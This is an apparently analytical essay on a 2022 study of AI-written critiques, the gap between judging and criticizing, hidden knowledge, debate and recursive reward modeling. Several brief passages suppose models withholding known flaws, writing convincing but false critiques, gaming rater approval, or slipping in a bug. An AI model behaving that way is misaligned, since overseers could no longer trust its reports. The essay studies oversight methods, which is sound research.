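For example, if a model's scores are right in 80% of mixed pairs, the CD gap turns negative once the model can name a real error in more than 60% of its wrong answers. This holds even if it criticizes the other wrong answers incorrectly and invents errors in every right answer, because the worst outcome for a pair is a coin toss.

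Valid critiques are especially easy to find on RACE. If each question has four options, as in the paper's example, there are only six possible critiques of a pair of answers, because the critic picks one of two questions and one of its three other options. When one answer is wrong, a random guess is valid one time in six. For a seven-digit sum with one wrong digit, a random guess at the position and the correct value would be valid about one time in 63. Trained models don't guess at random, but with so few possibilities, a vague suspicion is more likely to lead to a valid critique. This fits the researchers' remark that criticizing is easy on RACE compared with knowing when to criticize.

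Critiques can also come close to an oracle without being nearly perfect. Suppose a model answers 60% of its RACE tasks correctly. An oracle choosing between two answers would raise this to 84%. If the model names a real error in 80% of its wrong answers, choosing by its critiques gives 79.2%, 4.8 points below the oracle.

A direct test of the explanation would replace the program with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is valid. Saunders and colleagues suspect that critiques would then fall behind verdicts on these tasks too, but did not test this. They would first have had to train the models to make this estimate, since the artificial tasks had no helpfulness round.

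They also describe two ways in which critiques could do better than one-word verdicts without an oracle. Writing a critique may help a model judge the answer, much as writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought) often helps language models solve problems. Critiquing also uses more computation than giving a one-word verdict, especially if the model searches through many critiques. In both cases the advantage would come from the model rather than its checker, and a developer could use it by having the model write critiques before it judges.

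### Why an oracle did not help enough on 3-SAT

The same program-checked setup produced a positive gap on 3-SAT. The models separated right assignments from wrong ones better with their scores than with their critiques, even when an oracle discarded the false critiques. Since f is zero here too, lenient checking can't explain the gap. This is probably the study's clearest case of a model detecting errors that it can't reliably point out.

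One possible reason is that the model can combine several weak suspicions in a verdict but has to choose one for a critique. Suppose that three clauses look equally suspicious in every wrong answer, but only one is broken. The model may be almost certain that the answer is wrong, but its critique will name the broken clause only a third of the time. Choosing by critique would then give the right answer in 67% of mixed pairs, and scores more accurate than that would produce a positive CD gap.

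If this is what happened, the problem would be easy to fix, since three different critiques would cover all three suspicious clauses. But the model might recognize wrong assignments from an overall pattern rather than a particular clause, and then extra critiques would help much less. We can't tell from the study which happened, because the researchers reported results for additional critiques only on summaries.

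### Could petty critiques explain the gap on summaries?

When a labeler checks the critiques, f can be well above zero, because labelers accepted even some petty complaints. The next table shows how this can affect the CD gap, assuming that scores identify the better summary 80% of the time and that labelers accept 75% of the critiques of the worse summary and don't grade their severity.

| Accepted critiques of the better summary | Pairwise accuracy of critiques | CD gap (win rate) |
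|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | −3.75 points |
| 15% | 80% | 0 points |
| 35% | 70% | +5 points |

The model finds and states flaws in the worse summary equally well in all three rows. The only difference is how often labelers accept complaints about the better summary, and this alone turns a negative gap into a positive one. The gap could therefore have different signs for addition and summaries mainly because of how critiques are checked, not because the model detects flaws that it fails to state.

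The study doesn't test this hypothesis. Saunders and colleagues don't report how often labelers accepted critiques of the better and the worse summary in a pair, but they acknowledge that some critiques labelers found with the model's help were unimportant or nit-picky. However, labelers graded severity, so a serious omission could outweigh a spelling mistake, and the 3-SAT result shows that a positive gap can arise without any petty critiques.

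Saunders and colleagues offer another reason to expect a larger gap on realistic tasks. The model might recognize from a summary's style which labeler wrote it, and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to have flaws. Its verdict would then be useful even if it had not found a flaw in the summary, and no critique could match that verdict. Answers to the artificial tasks contain no such clues.

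### Giving the critic more chances

The main result for summaries uses a single critique of each summary, which may be an unfair test of a model that could have written a better one at the next attempt. The researchers therefore compared the standard version of C with four others:

| Version | Critiques written | How they affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard C | 1 per summary | A person grades the critique's validity and severity |
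| Best of eight, with a person | 8 per summary | A person grades only the critique with the highest helpfulness score |
| All eight, with a person | 8 per summary | A person sees all eight, and the most severe valid one counts |
| One critique, no person | 1 per summary | A high helpfulness score counts against the summary |
| Best of eight, no person | 8 per summary | The highest of the eight helpfulness scores counts against the summary |

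Both new versions of C that used a person beat standard C, and showing the person all eight critiques worked better than showing only the one the model rated highest. But even with all eight, critiques seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

The improvement from preselection is encouraging because it takes no extra human time. The person still checks one critique per summary, so the gain comes from the model's ability to sort its own critiques. Showing all eight takes much more work, because the person has up to 16 critiques to check for each pair of summaries.

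Seeing more critiques may not help people pick the better summary. In a hypothetical example, labelers accept 40% of critiques of the worse summary and 20% of critiques of the better one. If the critiques are independent, at least one of eight will be acceptable for 98% of the worse summaries and 83% of the better ones. A person who only accepts or rejects critiques would then find fault with both summaries in most pairs, and would pick the better one 58% of the time with eight critiques, compared with 60% with one.

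Grading the severity of critiques changes this. Suppose that when labelers accept critiques of both summaries, comparing severity identifies the better summary 75% of the time. Accuracy then rises to 78% with eight critiques, but only to 62% with one. Knowing only that a summary has some flaw therefore helps the person little compared with seeing its worst flaw.

Real critiques overlap, so the gain from eight would be smaller than in this example. All six critiques that a labeler accepted in the earlier sample about Noël Oakeshott were about her children. If the model had overlooked a more serious error in that summary, most of its attempts would have been wasted.

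Still, this check strengthens the evidence for a real gap on summaries. With eight critiques per summary, a person has many more chances to discard false ones, which should favor C. Ties should also be rarer, because a person is much less likely to reject every critique of both summaries when each has eight. The discriminator seems to have kept its lead despite these advantages, although Saunders and colleagues show the result only in a graph and describe it cautiously.

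Picking the critique with the highest helpfulness score from eight attempts is a simple substitute for training the critic to write more helpful critiques, and training could produce better ones. McAleese and colleagues later trained critics this way with reinforcement learning, and evaluators preferred the resulting critiques of naturally occurring code errors to human critiques in 63% of cases. The 2022 critiques of summaries had been helpful less often than labelers' critiques. This shows that critics can improve a great deal, but comparing their critiques with human ones doesn't measure whether a model's critiques have caught up with its own verdicts.

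### Leaving the person out

Using the model's helpfulness score for one critique, without a human check, appeared to work about as well as the standard version of C. So on summaries, the human check seems to have added little that the model couldn't predict. Two opposite effects may also have canceled out, since the model's score is less reliable than a careful person's judgment but rarely leaves a tie.

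The results for eight critiques without a person are harder to interpret. Saunders and colleagues write in the text that using more critiques does not seem clearly useful, but they write in the graph's caption that it seems to improve the choice for large models. They also call the results noisy and confusing, so the safest conclusion is that any benefit was small or limited to the larger models.

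Helpfulness scores are also a questionable way to compare summaries, because they predict whether a labeler will accept a critique, and a labeler can accept a critique of a trivial flaw. One critique of the summary about Oakeshott received a helpfulness score of 0.948, but the summary's critiqueability score was only 0.480. Taken literally, these scores contradict each other, because a summary with a valid critique must have a flaw.

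The training data probably explain this. Labelers had to find a flaw on their own to label a summary as flawed, but they only had to agree with a critique to label it as helpful. Many people wouldn't notice that the children's names are missing but would accept the complaint once they read it. A low critiqueability score may therefore mean that the flaw is easy to overlook or too small to bother with, and the helpfulness score doesn't measure either. Saunders and colleagues say that a model trained to predict severity would have been better suited to comparing summaries, but they did not train one.

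### Honest and misleading summaries

The last check used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from the assistance experiment, so the correct choice did not depend on anyone noticing a flaw. Saunders and colleagues had their largest model choose between the summaries in each pair, once by its critiqueability scores and once by the helpfulness scores of its critiques. They counted how often it picked the honest one.

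This was a preliminary test of debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In the simplest, two-step version, one model gives an answer and another criticizes it. The judge accepts the answer only if the critique is not helpful. In the test, the helpfulness score replaced the judge. The model wrote several critiques of each summary at temperature 0.5, and the highest helpfulness score among them counted against the summary.

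The model chose the honest summary more often when it wrote more critiques, but never as often as when it chose by critiqueability score. The improvement also appeared to level off below that rate, so writing even more critiques probably would not have closed the gap.

In this test, the same labeler wrote both summaries in a pair, so the discriminator couldn't gain anything by identifying the labeler and predicting how careful that person usually is. But people may write differently when they are trying to mislead, and the discriminator's score could reflect that difference even if the model didn't detect the flaw.

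Honest summaries can also contain real flaws, which may explain why the improvement leveled off. As the model writes more critiques, it becomes more likely to mention the planted flaw, but also to find a valid complaint about the honest summary. Once the best critique of each summary is almost certain to be valid, helpfulness scores can no longer show which summary is worse. A judge who compared the two flaws might still choose correctly.

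Saunders and colleagues share this concern that their helpfulness model may favor nit-picky critiques over severe ones. They expect that it would help to model severity, or to train a model on which of two summaries people prefer after reading the critiques. They also note that larger models might get better results.

Their other main caveat is that summaries are too easy to judge, so labelers' mistakes may mostly be occasional carelessness. Debate should be more useful where people repeatedly make the same mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common but undiscovered type of security vulnerability. People would label the affected code as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels would too. But a person might be able to confirm the vulnerability once a critique pointed it out, and a model trained to predict that judgment could reward the critique.

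For a future artificial task, they suggest 2QBF, a type of logic problem in which a critique is much easier to check than an answer. The solver has to choose values for one group of variables so that a formula stays true whatever values the second group takes. A critique gives one set of values for the second group that makes the formula false, and a program can check it by filling them in. Judging the answer without a critique might require checking every possible set, and there are more than a million if the second group has 20 variables. Models should therefore find it easy to learn to recognize valid critiques but hard to learn to give correct verdicts, so critiques would have a much better chance of helping than they do with summaries.

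### How much of the gap depends on the measure

The size of the CD gap on summaries depends on how C is measured. A single critique makes the models look worse at criticizing than they are, since preselecting the best of eight improves the result without adding work for the person. The measured gaps also depend on who or what checks the critiques. The negative gaps on addition and RACE are probably due in large part to a program that never accepts a false critique, and labelers who accept petty complaints may have pushed the gap on summaries in the other direction.

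The discriminator's lead on summaries is harder to dismiss. It seems to have remained when people saw eight critiques instead of one, and it remained on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, where the choice didn't depend on a labeler's judgment. On 3-SAT, verdicts beat critiques even with a perfect checker. Lenient checking or bad luck with a single critique is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

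Every check on summaries used critics trained only to imitate labelers, and the versions without a person couldn't distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones. A better critic with a good measure of severity might have closed the gap. These checks add little support for the finding that the gap stayed constant with scale, because the trends on the artificial tasks were inconsistent and the test with misleading summaries used only the largest model.

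## Whether the gap shows that models know of flaws they do not state

OpenAI concluded from the positive CD gap on summaries that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". In their abstract, Saunders and colleagues claimed only that large models may have such knowledge. The measurements support part of the claim. A model's verdicts contain some information about which summary is better that its checked critiques do not, but it is less clear that this information is about flaws.

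### From the gap to unstated knowledge

The inference has four steps:

1. Choosing by a model's scores gives better summaries than choosing by its critiques, even after a person has checked the critiques.
2. The scores and the critiques come from one model, which reads the same passage and summary both times.
3. The model therefore has information about the quality of summaries that its critiques leave out.
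4. That information is about particular flaws.

The first step, the measurement itself, is weakest where it relies on a person to judge the model's critiques. If that person rejects a valid critique, the comparison counts this as the model's failure, even though the model stated the flaw.

The second step is true, and joint training does rule out that the judge is simply a more capable model than the critic. But the two tasks may still draw on different information, because one set of weights can carry out different computations for different requests. Training can tie a one-word verdict to anything in the model's internal state that helps predict the label, whereas a critique has to be a sentence that resembles what a labeler would write.

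The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a separate argument. A teacher who knows that a pupil's essays usually contain mistakes can give the next one a low mark without reading it and usually be right, but couldn't name a mistake in it.

### Other reasons why verdicts might do better

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may recognize a labeler's style, which could let it predict flaws without identifying them. This doesn't quite fit their main comparison, in which the model wrote both summaries, unless some summaries imitate careful labelers and others careless ones. But the training labels contained a similar cue. When labelers rewrote a summary one flaw at a time, the last version counted as flawless and the earlier ones as flawed. The model could have learned that text that looks thoroughly edited is usually labeled flawless.

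Hiding the passage would expose such cues, because if the score still favors the better summary, it can't come from checking the summary against its source. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran this kind of test on logic problems. The model read premises and judged whether a conclusion followed. The researchers made the wrong conclusions by altering the right ones. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to tell right conclusions from wrong ones.

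For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe ranked a correct conclusion above a wrong one about 96% of the time. Without the premises, it still did so 82% of the time, partly because a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. When the wrong conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, the probe's accuracy was only 59% without the premises but 92% with them. Much of a classifier's success can therefore come from cues that have little to do with the error.

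Random sampling may also put critiques at a disadvantage to verdicts. The researchers read the critiqueability score directly as a probability, but they sampled the critiques. For summaries, they sampled the critique at the same random temperature as the summary, so the model may have been able to write a better critique than the one it produced. It also had to write only one critique, which didn't have to address the worst flaw. More attempts improved the choice, but apparently not enough to match the verdicts. On the artificial tasks, the researchers sampled critiques at temperature 0, so an unlucky sample can't explain the positive gap on 3-SAT.

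Imitation may also explain the gap. A critic that copies labelers will prefer common complaints to unusual ones, even when the unusual one is more serious. But this explanation has a limit, because the discriminator learned from the same labelers. A summary counted as flawed only if a labeler had written a critique of it, so the model was not trained to answer "yes" for kinds of flaws that labelers never describe.

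People may also reject valid critiques. One of the study's ten sample questions asks what is strange about a story, and the model answers only that the story is about a world with an eighth day. The labeler accepted the critique "The answer could mention the Transitioners" but rejected two others that differed in little more than saying "should" instead of "could". The model gave all three similar helpfulness scores, between 0.709 and 0.744. In the main comparison, the person sees only one critique of each summary, so the result could have depended on which wording the model happened to produce. Having several people check each critique would show how often this happens. It can't happen on 3-SAT, where a program checks the answers.

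The last explanation, which may also apply to 3-SAT, is that a score can combine many weak cues. Suppose two summaries contain ten details each. The model can't tell which details are wrong, but it has learned that details like those in the first summary are wrong 10% of the time, and details like those in the second 5% of the time. If errors are independent, the first summary has a 65% chance of containing at least one and the second a 40% chance, so the model scores the first as worse. When exactly one of the two has an error, this ranking is right 74% of the time.

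The same model can only write a critique by picking a detail at random and calling it wrong. Even if a perfect checker discards every false critique, choosing by critique is right only 57% of the time. The CD gap is large even though the model does not know of any particular error.

### "Can't say", "doesn't say" and "has only a cue"

OpenAI's phrase "can't or don't articulate" covers two different cases, and the model with ten uncertain details is a third:

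| Case | What the model has | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not state the flaw when asked this way | A specific flaw that it can put into words | Another request, more attempts or time to reason produces a valid critique |
| It cannot state the flaw | Information tied to a specific flaw, but no usable description | Repairing the flaw changes the score, but no request produces the critique |
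| It has only a statistical cue | Nothing about a specific flaw | The score works without the passage, or barely changes when someone repairs the flaw |

The first case is the easiest to establish because a successful request is enough. The 2022 data suggest that it accounts for part of the gap on summaries. People chose better summaries when the model picked the best of eight critiques, so the model could evidently produce and recognize better critiques than it usually gave on its first attempt.

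The data on summaries can't separate the other two cases. If a model fails to produce a critique in eight or even a hundred attempts, it may be unable to put a flaw into words, or it may never have identified a specific flaw. Labelers' rewrites could help separate these cases, since each was supposed to fix a single flaw. If the critiqueability score falls after a rewrite, the score may depend on that flaw. Saunders and colleagues held back 1,823 rewriting tasks for testing but don't report scores before and after the rewrites. Rewriting also makes a summary look more edited, so the comparison would need a control set of rewrites that changed only the style.

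On 3-SAT, a flaw is always easy to put into words, because every wrong answer breaks at least one clause and a critique can name that clause in a single line. If the model doesn't state the flaw, it may have failed to find the broken clause, or it may have found it but been unable to pass that information on to its critique.

The flaws planted in misleading summaries could also be put into words, and the discriminator still did better on those summaries than the model's critiques did. However, it may have responded to the style of the summaries rather than to their flaws.

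### Leike's reading of a small gap

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike treated the gap as probably the closest available measure of latent knowledge, which is knowledge that a model has but people have not managed to elicit. A large gap would imply that models know of many flaws that they don't mention when simply asked.

He found the measured gap "surprisingly small". His team had since struggled to find a clean way to show the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, both in toy tasks and on a code dataset they had made for this purpose. He asked why the problem was so hard to exhibit in today's models if it was really a large one. He was still worried that the gap didn't shrink with model size, and he warned that systems not yet smarter than people don't pose the real problem.

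Leike gives no figure for the gap, and the win-rate scale makes differences look small. If labelers pick the better summary 85% of the time, a 3-point gap on that scale corresponds to a true difference of almost 9 points in pairwise accuracy. The human check, which helps only the critiques, may narrow the gap further.

More importantly, the gap is an average. Suppose that in 2% of pairs the choice depends on a serious flaw that the scores always detect and the critiques never mention. Choosing by critique would then be right only half the time in those pairs, which would lower its overall accuracy by 1 percentage point and add half a point to the gap in win rates. That effect would be too small to notice in the 2022 results. A small gap would therefore give a supervisor little assurance that critiques mention rare but dangerous flaws.

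Leike's team had difficulty finding other examples, which is some evidence that the problem was mild in 2022 models. But the CD gap can reveal only flaws that the discriminator detects, so it would miss knowledge that affects neither the verdict nor the critique. The study's 3-SAT result is also hard to reconcile with the claim, since 3-SAT is a toy task with a positive gap. Leike doesn't discuss this result. He may not have considered it a clean example, because weak suspicions about several clauses could also explain the gap.

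His worry about scale makes sense if the gap consists of knowledge that models fail to express. Larger models write better, so the gap should have closed if clumsy wording were the whole problem. However, results from five models, with such large error bars, can't show that the gap stayed constant.

### Could a discriminator hide what it knows?

The gap measures unstated knowledge only if the model's verdicts reveal what it knows. Leike argues that they largely do, because supervised training adjusts a discriminator's weights to make its verdicts match the labels. If some simple function of the model's activations predicts the labels well, training should find it. If the verdicts did not use relevant knowledge, they would match the labels less well, and training would correct this.

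Villuri and colleagues' findings support the mechanism. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in the main test, although the right answer to half of them was "no". A probe trained on labeled examples still recovered most of the right answers from the model's activations. The probe relied on information the model already had. On a second task, in which the model had to follow a path through a grid, the probe did only slightly better than chance when the paths were too long for the model to track.

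Leike's argument applies to the labels, though, and not directly to the flaws. If labelers overlook a certain kind of error, training teaches the discriminator to ignore it or leave it out of its verdict. The labels therefore give the least protection with errors that people don't notice, which are the errors a supervisor would find most useful to know about.

Training also acts only on the examples it contains, so a model could in principle give accurate verdicts on similar examples and withhold them elsewhere. Nothing in the 2022 study suggests that its models did this, but a low training error wouldn't rule it out.

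Even if the argument is right, it weakens the case that the gap consists of unstated flaws. Training that finds any simple function of the activations will also find style, length and other shortcuts if they help predict the labels. The better this training works, the better the discriminator may predict which summaries tend to be flawed without identifying what is wrong with them.

The same reasoning applies to the critic, which also learned through supervised training. If it had withheld a critique that labelers usually write, training would have corrected that. The gap is therefore weak evidence of concealment. A simpler explanation is that the two tasks reward different things. The discriminator has to predict whether a labeler will find any flaw, while the critic has to write one of many acceptable critiques.

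Saunders and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that some problems may be impossible to put into words. For example, a program might look wrong to an experienced reviewer because of dozens of small oddities, each harmless on its own. Their approach assumes that a model's reasons can be articulated, and they acknowledge that this assumption may fail on what could be a core difficulty of aligning AI. If it does, the gap might stay large even after much more work on critiques.

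The 2022 study provides little evidence on this question. A labeler who felt that something was wrong but couldn't name it could not record a flaw, because any rating below 7 required a critique. Unexplained impressions could still affect the direct comparisons between summaries, where labelers gave no reasons. They may contribute to the gap in win rates, but the study did not measure them separately.

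### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Later researchers have looked for unstated knowledge more directly, mostly with factual questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and compared several ways of scoring the answers. For each method, they calculated

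K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to write the answer or to call it true when asked. The internal score came from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

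In one example, the model was asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. Two answers were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer favored the right one in three pairs, and its probability of calling each answer true did so in five. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

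The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative advantage was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

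The CD gap compares the critiqueability score with the model's explanation in words. That score comes from output probabilities, so it is external in Gekhman and colleagues' terms, and anyone who can read it can see the flaws it detects. *Inside-Out* instead compares external scores with the model's internal state, without using explanations, so a model could have a large gap of one kind and none of the other. The 2022 discriminator was also trained on labels, as the probe was, so its verdicts probably missed less of the information in the activations than verdicts made without that training would.

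Gekhman and colleagues caution that a model can recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one, because it may only be representing its own uncertainty. They therefore measured whether the model could rank all the answers to a question. The same caution applies to summaries, but a summary has no comparable list of candidate flaws to rank, and a single score can't show which flaw, if any, the model has detected.

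Villuri and colleagues argue that much apparently hidden knowledge can be recovered from a model's output scores. Their small model always answered "yes", but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked right conclusions above wrong ones 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the probe. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's ranking advantage was less than 1 percentage point.

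A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out* or the 2022 study, since both use the order of the scores. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is more troubling for work on summaries. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, and considerably better for a 4-billion-parameter model. The critiqueability score would need to beat a similar baseline to show that it detects more than such features.

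Other recent work suggests that a better prompt can recover much of what models fail to say. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original text preceding it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

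Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. If a model passed each question for 93% of facts and its failures were independent, it would "know" only 75% of them. Still, when the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt or context may often elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

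Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning let models answer simple factual questions that were otherwise practically out of reach, although inventing facts during the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't by default search their memory as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. It adds that the reasoning that triggers a memory need not make sense to a person. A model might therefore reach the right verdict through reasoning that would be useless as a critique.

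None of these experiments asked a model to explain a flaw in a summary. The closest equivalent would be to let the model reason about the passage before it names a flaw. The 2022 critics could not do this because they wrote their critique immediately after the word "Yes". Reasoning would probably improve the verdicts too, so a fair test would have to allow it for both critiques and verdicts.

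## What the results were taken to imply for AI-assisted oversight

Saunders and colleagues also discuss what each gap implies for training a model with critiques, and they label this discussion highly speculative. They imagine a task that people cannot judge reliably alone but can after reading good critiques. Topic-based summarization is not such a task, so the argument is about harder tasks that the study did not test.

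### What each gap predicts about training

Using critiques to train a model requires at least a positive GC gap. If critiques select better summaries than chance does, rewarding the selected summaries would at first push the model towards better ones. The 2022 models met this requirement, but choosing between two ordinary summaries tests only the first small step of training. As training continues, the model writes summaries unlike those it started with, and the critic may miss flaws that the earlier summaries didn't have.

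In the argument about a negative GC gap, G and C have looser meanings. G is the quality the model could reach if someone graded all its summaries correctly, and C is the quality it can reach when people grade them with the help of its critiques. If C is lower, the model can write some good summaries but can't always explain why a worse one is worse. Training then doesn't discourage the worse one, so Saunders and colleagues expect the model to drift towards summaries that look good to people but aren't. They propose training the critic until C is at least as high as G.

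The measured GC gap can't show whether a model meets this condition, because it compares critiques with the model's current average rather than its potential. A model could have a positive measured gap and still be unable to explain what makes its best summaries better than the rest.

Closing the CD gap is a more ambitious goal. If a model could explain why every poor summary is poor, people could easily notice misleading ones. Saunders and colleagues think this would plausibly be a substantial step towards solving the technical side of alignment. A model that explains every flaw should have no positive CD gap, but some flaws may still go unexplained when there is no gap, because the gap is an average and doesn't reflect flaws that the scores also fail to reflect.

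### A flaw the model can avoid but cannot explain

An invented example shows how training could go wrong. The narrator of a story praises his brother-in-law's generosity, and only small details reveal that he is being sarcastic. A model usually conveys the sarcasm when it summarizes the story, because it has learned from many similar stories how to read such passages. Sometimes it takes the praise literally, and when asked to criticize that summary, it writes only that the brother-in-law's name is missing.

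Suppose labelers compare the two kinds of summary, and the developers reward whichever kind wins more often. Labelers who skim the story choose the literal version 60% of the time because it is simpler. If a critique points out the sarcasm, they check the story and always choose the other version. If the critic does this for a share c of the literal summaries, the literal version wins with probability

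0.6 × (1 − c)

If the critic never mentions the sarcasm, the literal version still wins 60% of comparisons. Training then makes the literal version more common, even though the model initially wrote the better version most of the time. Ratings would rise while the summaries got worse. In Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment, where people had no critic to help them, approval rose similarly although accuracy barely changed.

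Once c exceeds 1/6, labelers no longer choose the literal version most of the time, so an occasional good critique can be enough to reverse the direction of training. The critic has to be better when the flaw is more appealing. If labelers chose the literal version 80% of the time without help, c would have to exceed 3/8.

### Why not train on the discriminator's scores?

The models' scores led to better choices of summary than their critiques did, which suggests that developers could reward summaries with low critiqueability scores and do without critiques.

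Saunders and colleagues object that a discriminator learns from labels, which may be wrong on hard tasks, as in their example of the undiscovered security vulnerability. A discriminator trained on flawed labels might even prefer misleading outputs, and developers who used its scores to choose among many drafts would then choose misleading ones. Correct labels may be impossible to get, though they would be better than critiques because a model may be unable to explain some vulnerabilities.

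Saunders and colleagues also argue for critiques even when the discriminator looks excellent. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought argued for training AI systems to work in steps that people can understand, rather than rewarding them directly for good outcomes. Saunders and colleagues describe closing the CD gap as an attempt to make such a process competitive with a score. When outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, developers will be tempted to reward something easier to measure. They will also have little insight into how a system trained on outcomes behaves in unfamiliar cases. It could therefore be important to start improving understandable processes early, even if they don't yet work as well.

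However, the discriminator kept its lead even in the test with misleading summaries. From that test, Saunders and colleagues concluded that training on helpfulness labels might be no better than training directly on the labelers' critiques. Random mistakes in labels average out with enough data, so critiques have an advantage only where people consistently make the same mistakes, and the study could not show how common such mistakes were.

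The argument about process also has a weakness, because a critique is a claim about a summary and doesn't show how the model wrote the summary or arrived at its score. If developers rewarded critics for every critique that people accept, a critic might learn to write convincing but false critiques. People could follow these easily but would be no safer than if they relied on a score they couldn't interpret.

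Developers can use critiques and discriminators together. They can show critiques to labelers, collect better labels, and train a discriminator on those labels to improve its scores. For this purpose, whether critiques help labelers judge better matters more than whether they beat the current discriminator.

### Recursive reward modeling and debate

Recursive reward modeling builds on this arrangement. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings. In the recursive version, people give those ratings with help from an assistant, such as a critic, that developers have trained on an easier task people can judge. If critiques become too hard to check, developers can train another assistant to criticize the critiques. In two-step debate, by contrast, people judge only the critique.

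| Method | What people do | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Write summaries | Summaries like those people write |
| RLHF | Judge summaries | Summaries in which people find no flaws |
| Two-step recursive reward modeling | Judge critiques, and judge summaries with a critic's help | Summaries in which people find no flaws even with a critic's help |
| Two-step debate | Judge critiques | Summaries for which no critique convinces people |

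Saunders and colleagues compare ways of supervising a model with classes of problems in computer science. People who demonstrate a task can teach a model only what they can do themselves. If they judge its answers, they can also teach it to solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Critiques could let them supervise tasks on which even checking is hard, as long as they recognize a valid objection when they see one. Critiques of critiques would extend the range further. The analogy assumes the model has unlimited computing power and so finds a valid objection whenever one exists, which the 2022 models often failed to do.

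The 2022 results suggested that recursive reward modeling would be easier to start with than debate. The central step in recursive reward modeling is to give people better information before they judge, and labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques helped even though many were poor, because labelers could ignore those. Debate needs a reliable way to tell whether a critique is helpful, and in the preliminary debate test, the helpfulness scores never matched the discriminator.

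The comparison was uneven, though, because a person looked through up to eight critiques in the assistance experiment, while the debate test involved no people. Debate might have done better with human judges. The assistance experiment showed that people gave different and probably better labels. But Saunders and colleagues didn't train a summarizer on the labels from either method, so they didn't show that a model trained on those labels would write better summaries.

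The study made Leike more confident about recursive reward modeling. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that helping human evaluators was easier than he had expected. He suggested this might be because the labelers weren't very careful, or because models that aren't very smart can still be good at noticing random flaws. Either explanation would make the result less encouraging for harder tasks, where the evaluators may be careful experts and models may also overlook the remaining flaws.

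### What OpenAI concluded, and for which tasks

On June 13, 2022, OpenAI called reducing the gap between judging and criticizing "an important priority for our alignment research". In the long run, it wanted assistants that people could trust with all the cognitive work of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences. Saunders and colleagues proposed studying systematically how much training can improve critiques relative to the discriminator, and what keeps models from making their knowledge explicit.

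The CD gap has a drawback as a target because a developer can reduce it by training a worse discriminator, without improving any critiques. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if C has risen.

The gap is also hardest to measure on difficult tasks, where it matters most. Saunders and colleagues don't expect to know G or D on these tasks, because nobody can supply correct labels, so they might improve C without knowing how much more it could improve. Sandwiching is a partial workaround in which experts provide the labels for D and less knowledgeable people judge the same answers with a model's help. The CD gap then measures how far that help falls short of expertise.

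OpenAI presented the study as a proof of concept for assistance, and this modest description fits the evidence. People need only about ten minutes to judge a summary, and the researchers warn that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to a hard one. The study didn't use reinforcement learning, so no model had an incentive to find summaries whose flaws its critic would miss. The task also had no known right answers, so labelers' judgments mostly had to serve as both the training data and the test.

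Some tasks may not suit critiques. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. To judge the answer, people may have to ask complex economic questions, and to judge the answers to those questions, they may need predictions about the effects of climate change, so the evaluation never gets simpler than the original task. On subjective tasks, people may want different things from the same answer, so every version leaves someone with a complaint. A strong critic could still be useful there, because each person could choose the critiques they care about without having to find them all.

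### Can a researcher with a gap still be useful?

Leike argued in December 2022 that the gap doesn't have to close before AI can help with alignment research. He wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that speeds up people's work on making later systems safe. According to *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, such a system doesn't have to point out every flaw it knows of in a research proposal, provided people have another way to find the flaws. People would have to mistrust its work anyway and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

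He illustrates this with a model whose code relies on its "intuition" that a certain number is prime. The model has no evidence it can show anyone. A second model can point out that the evidence is missing, and people then reject the code, whether the intuition is right or the model is trying to slip in a bug. This is safe, but they might throw away efficient code that works.

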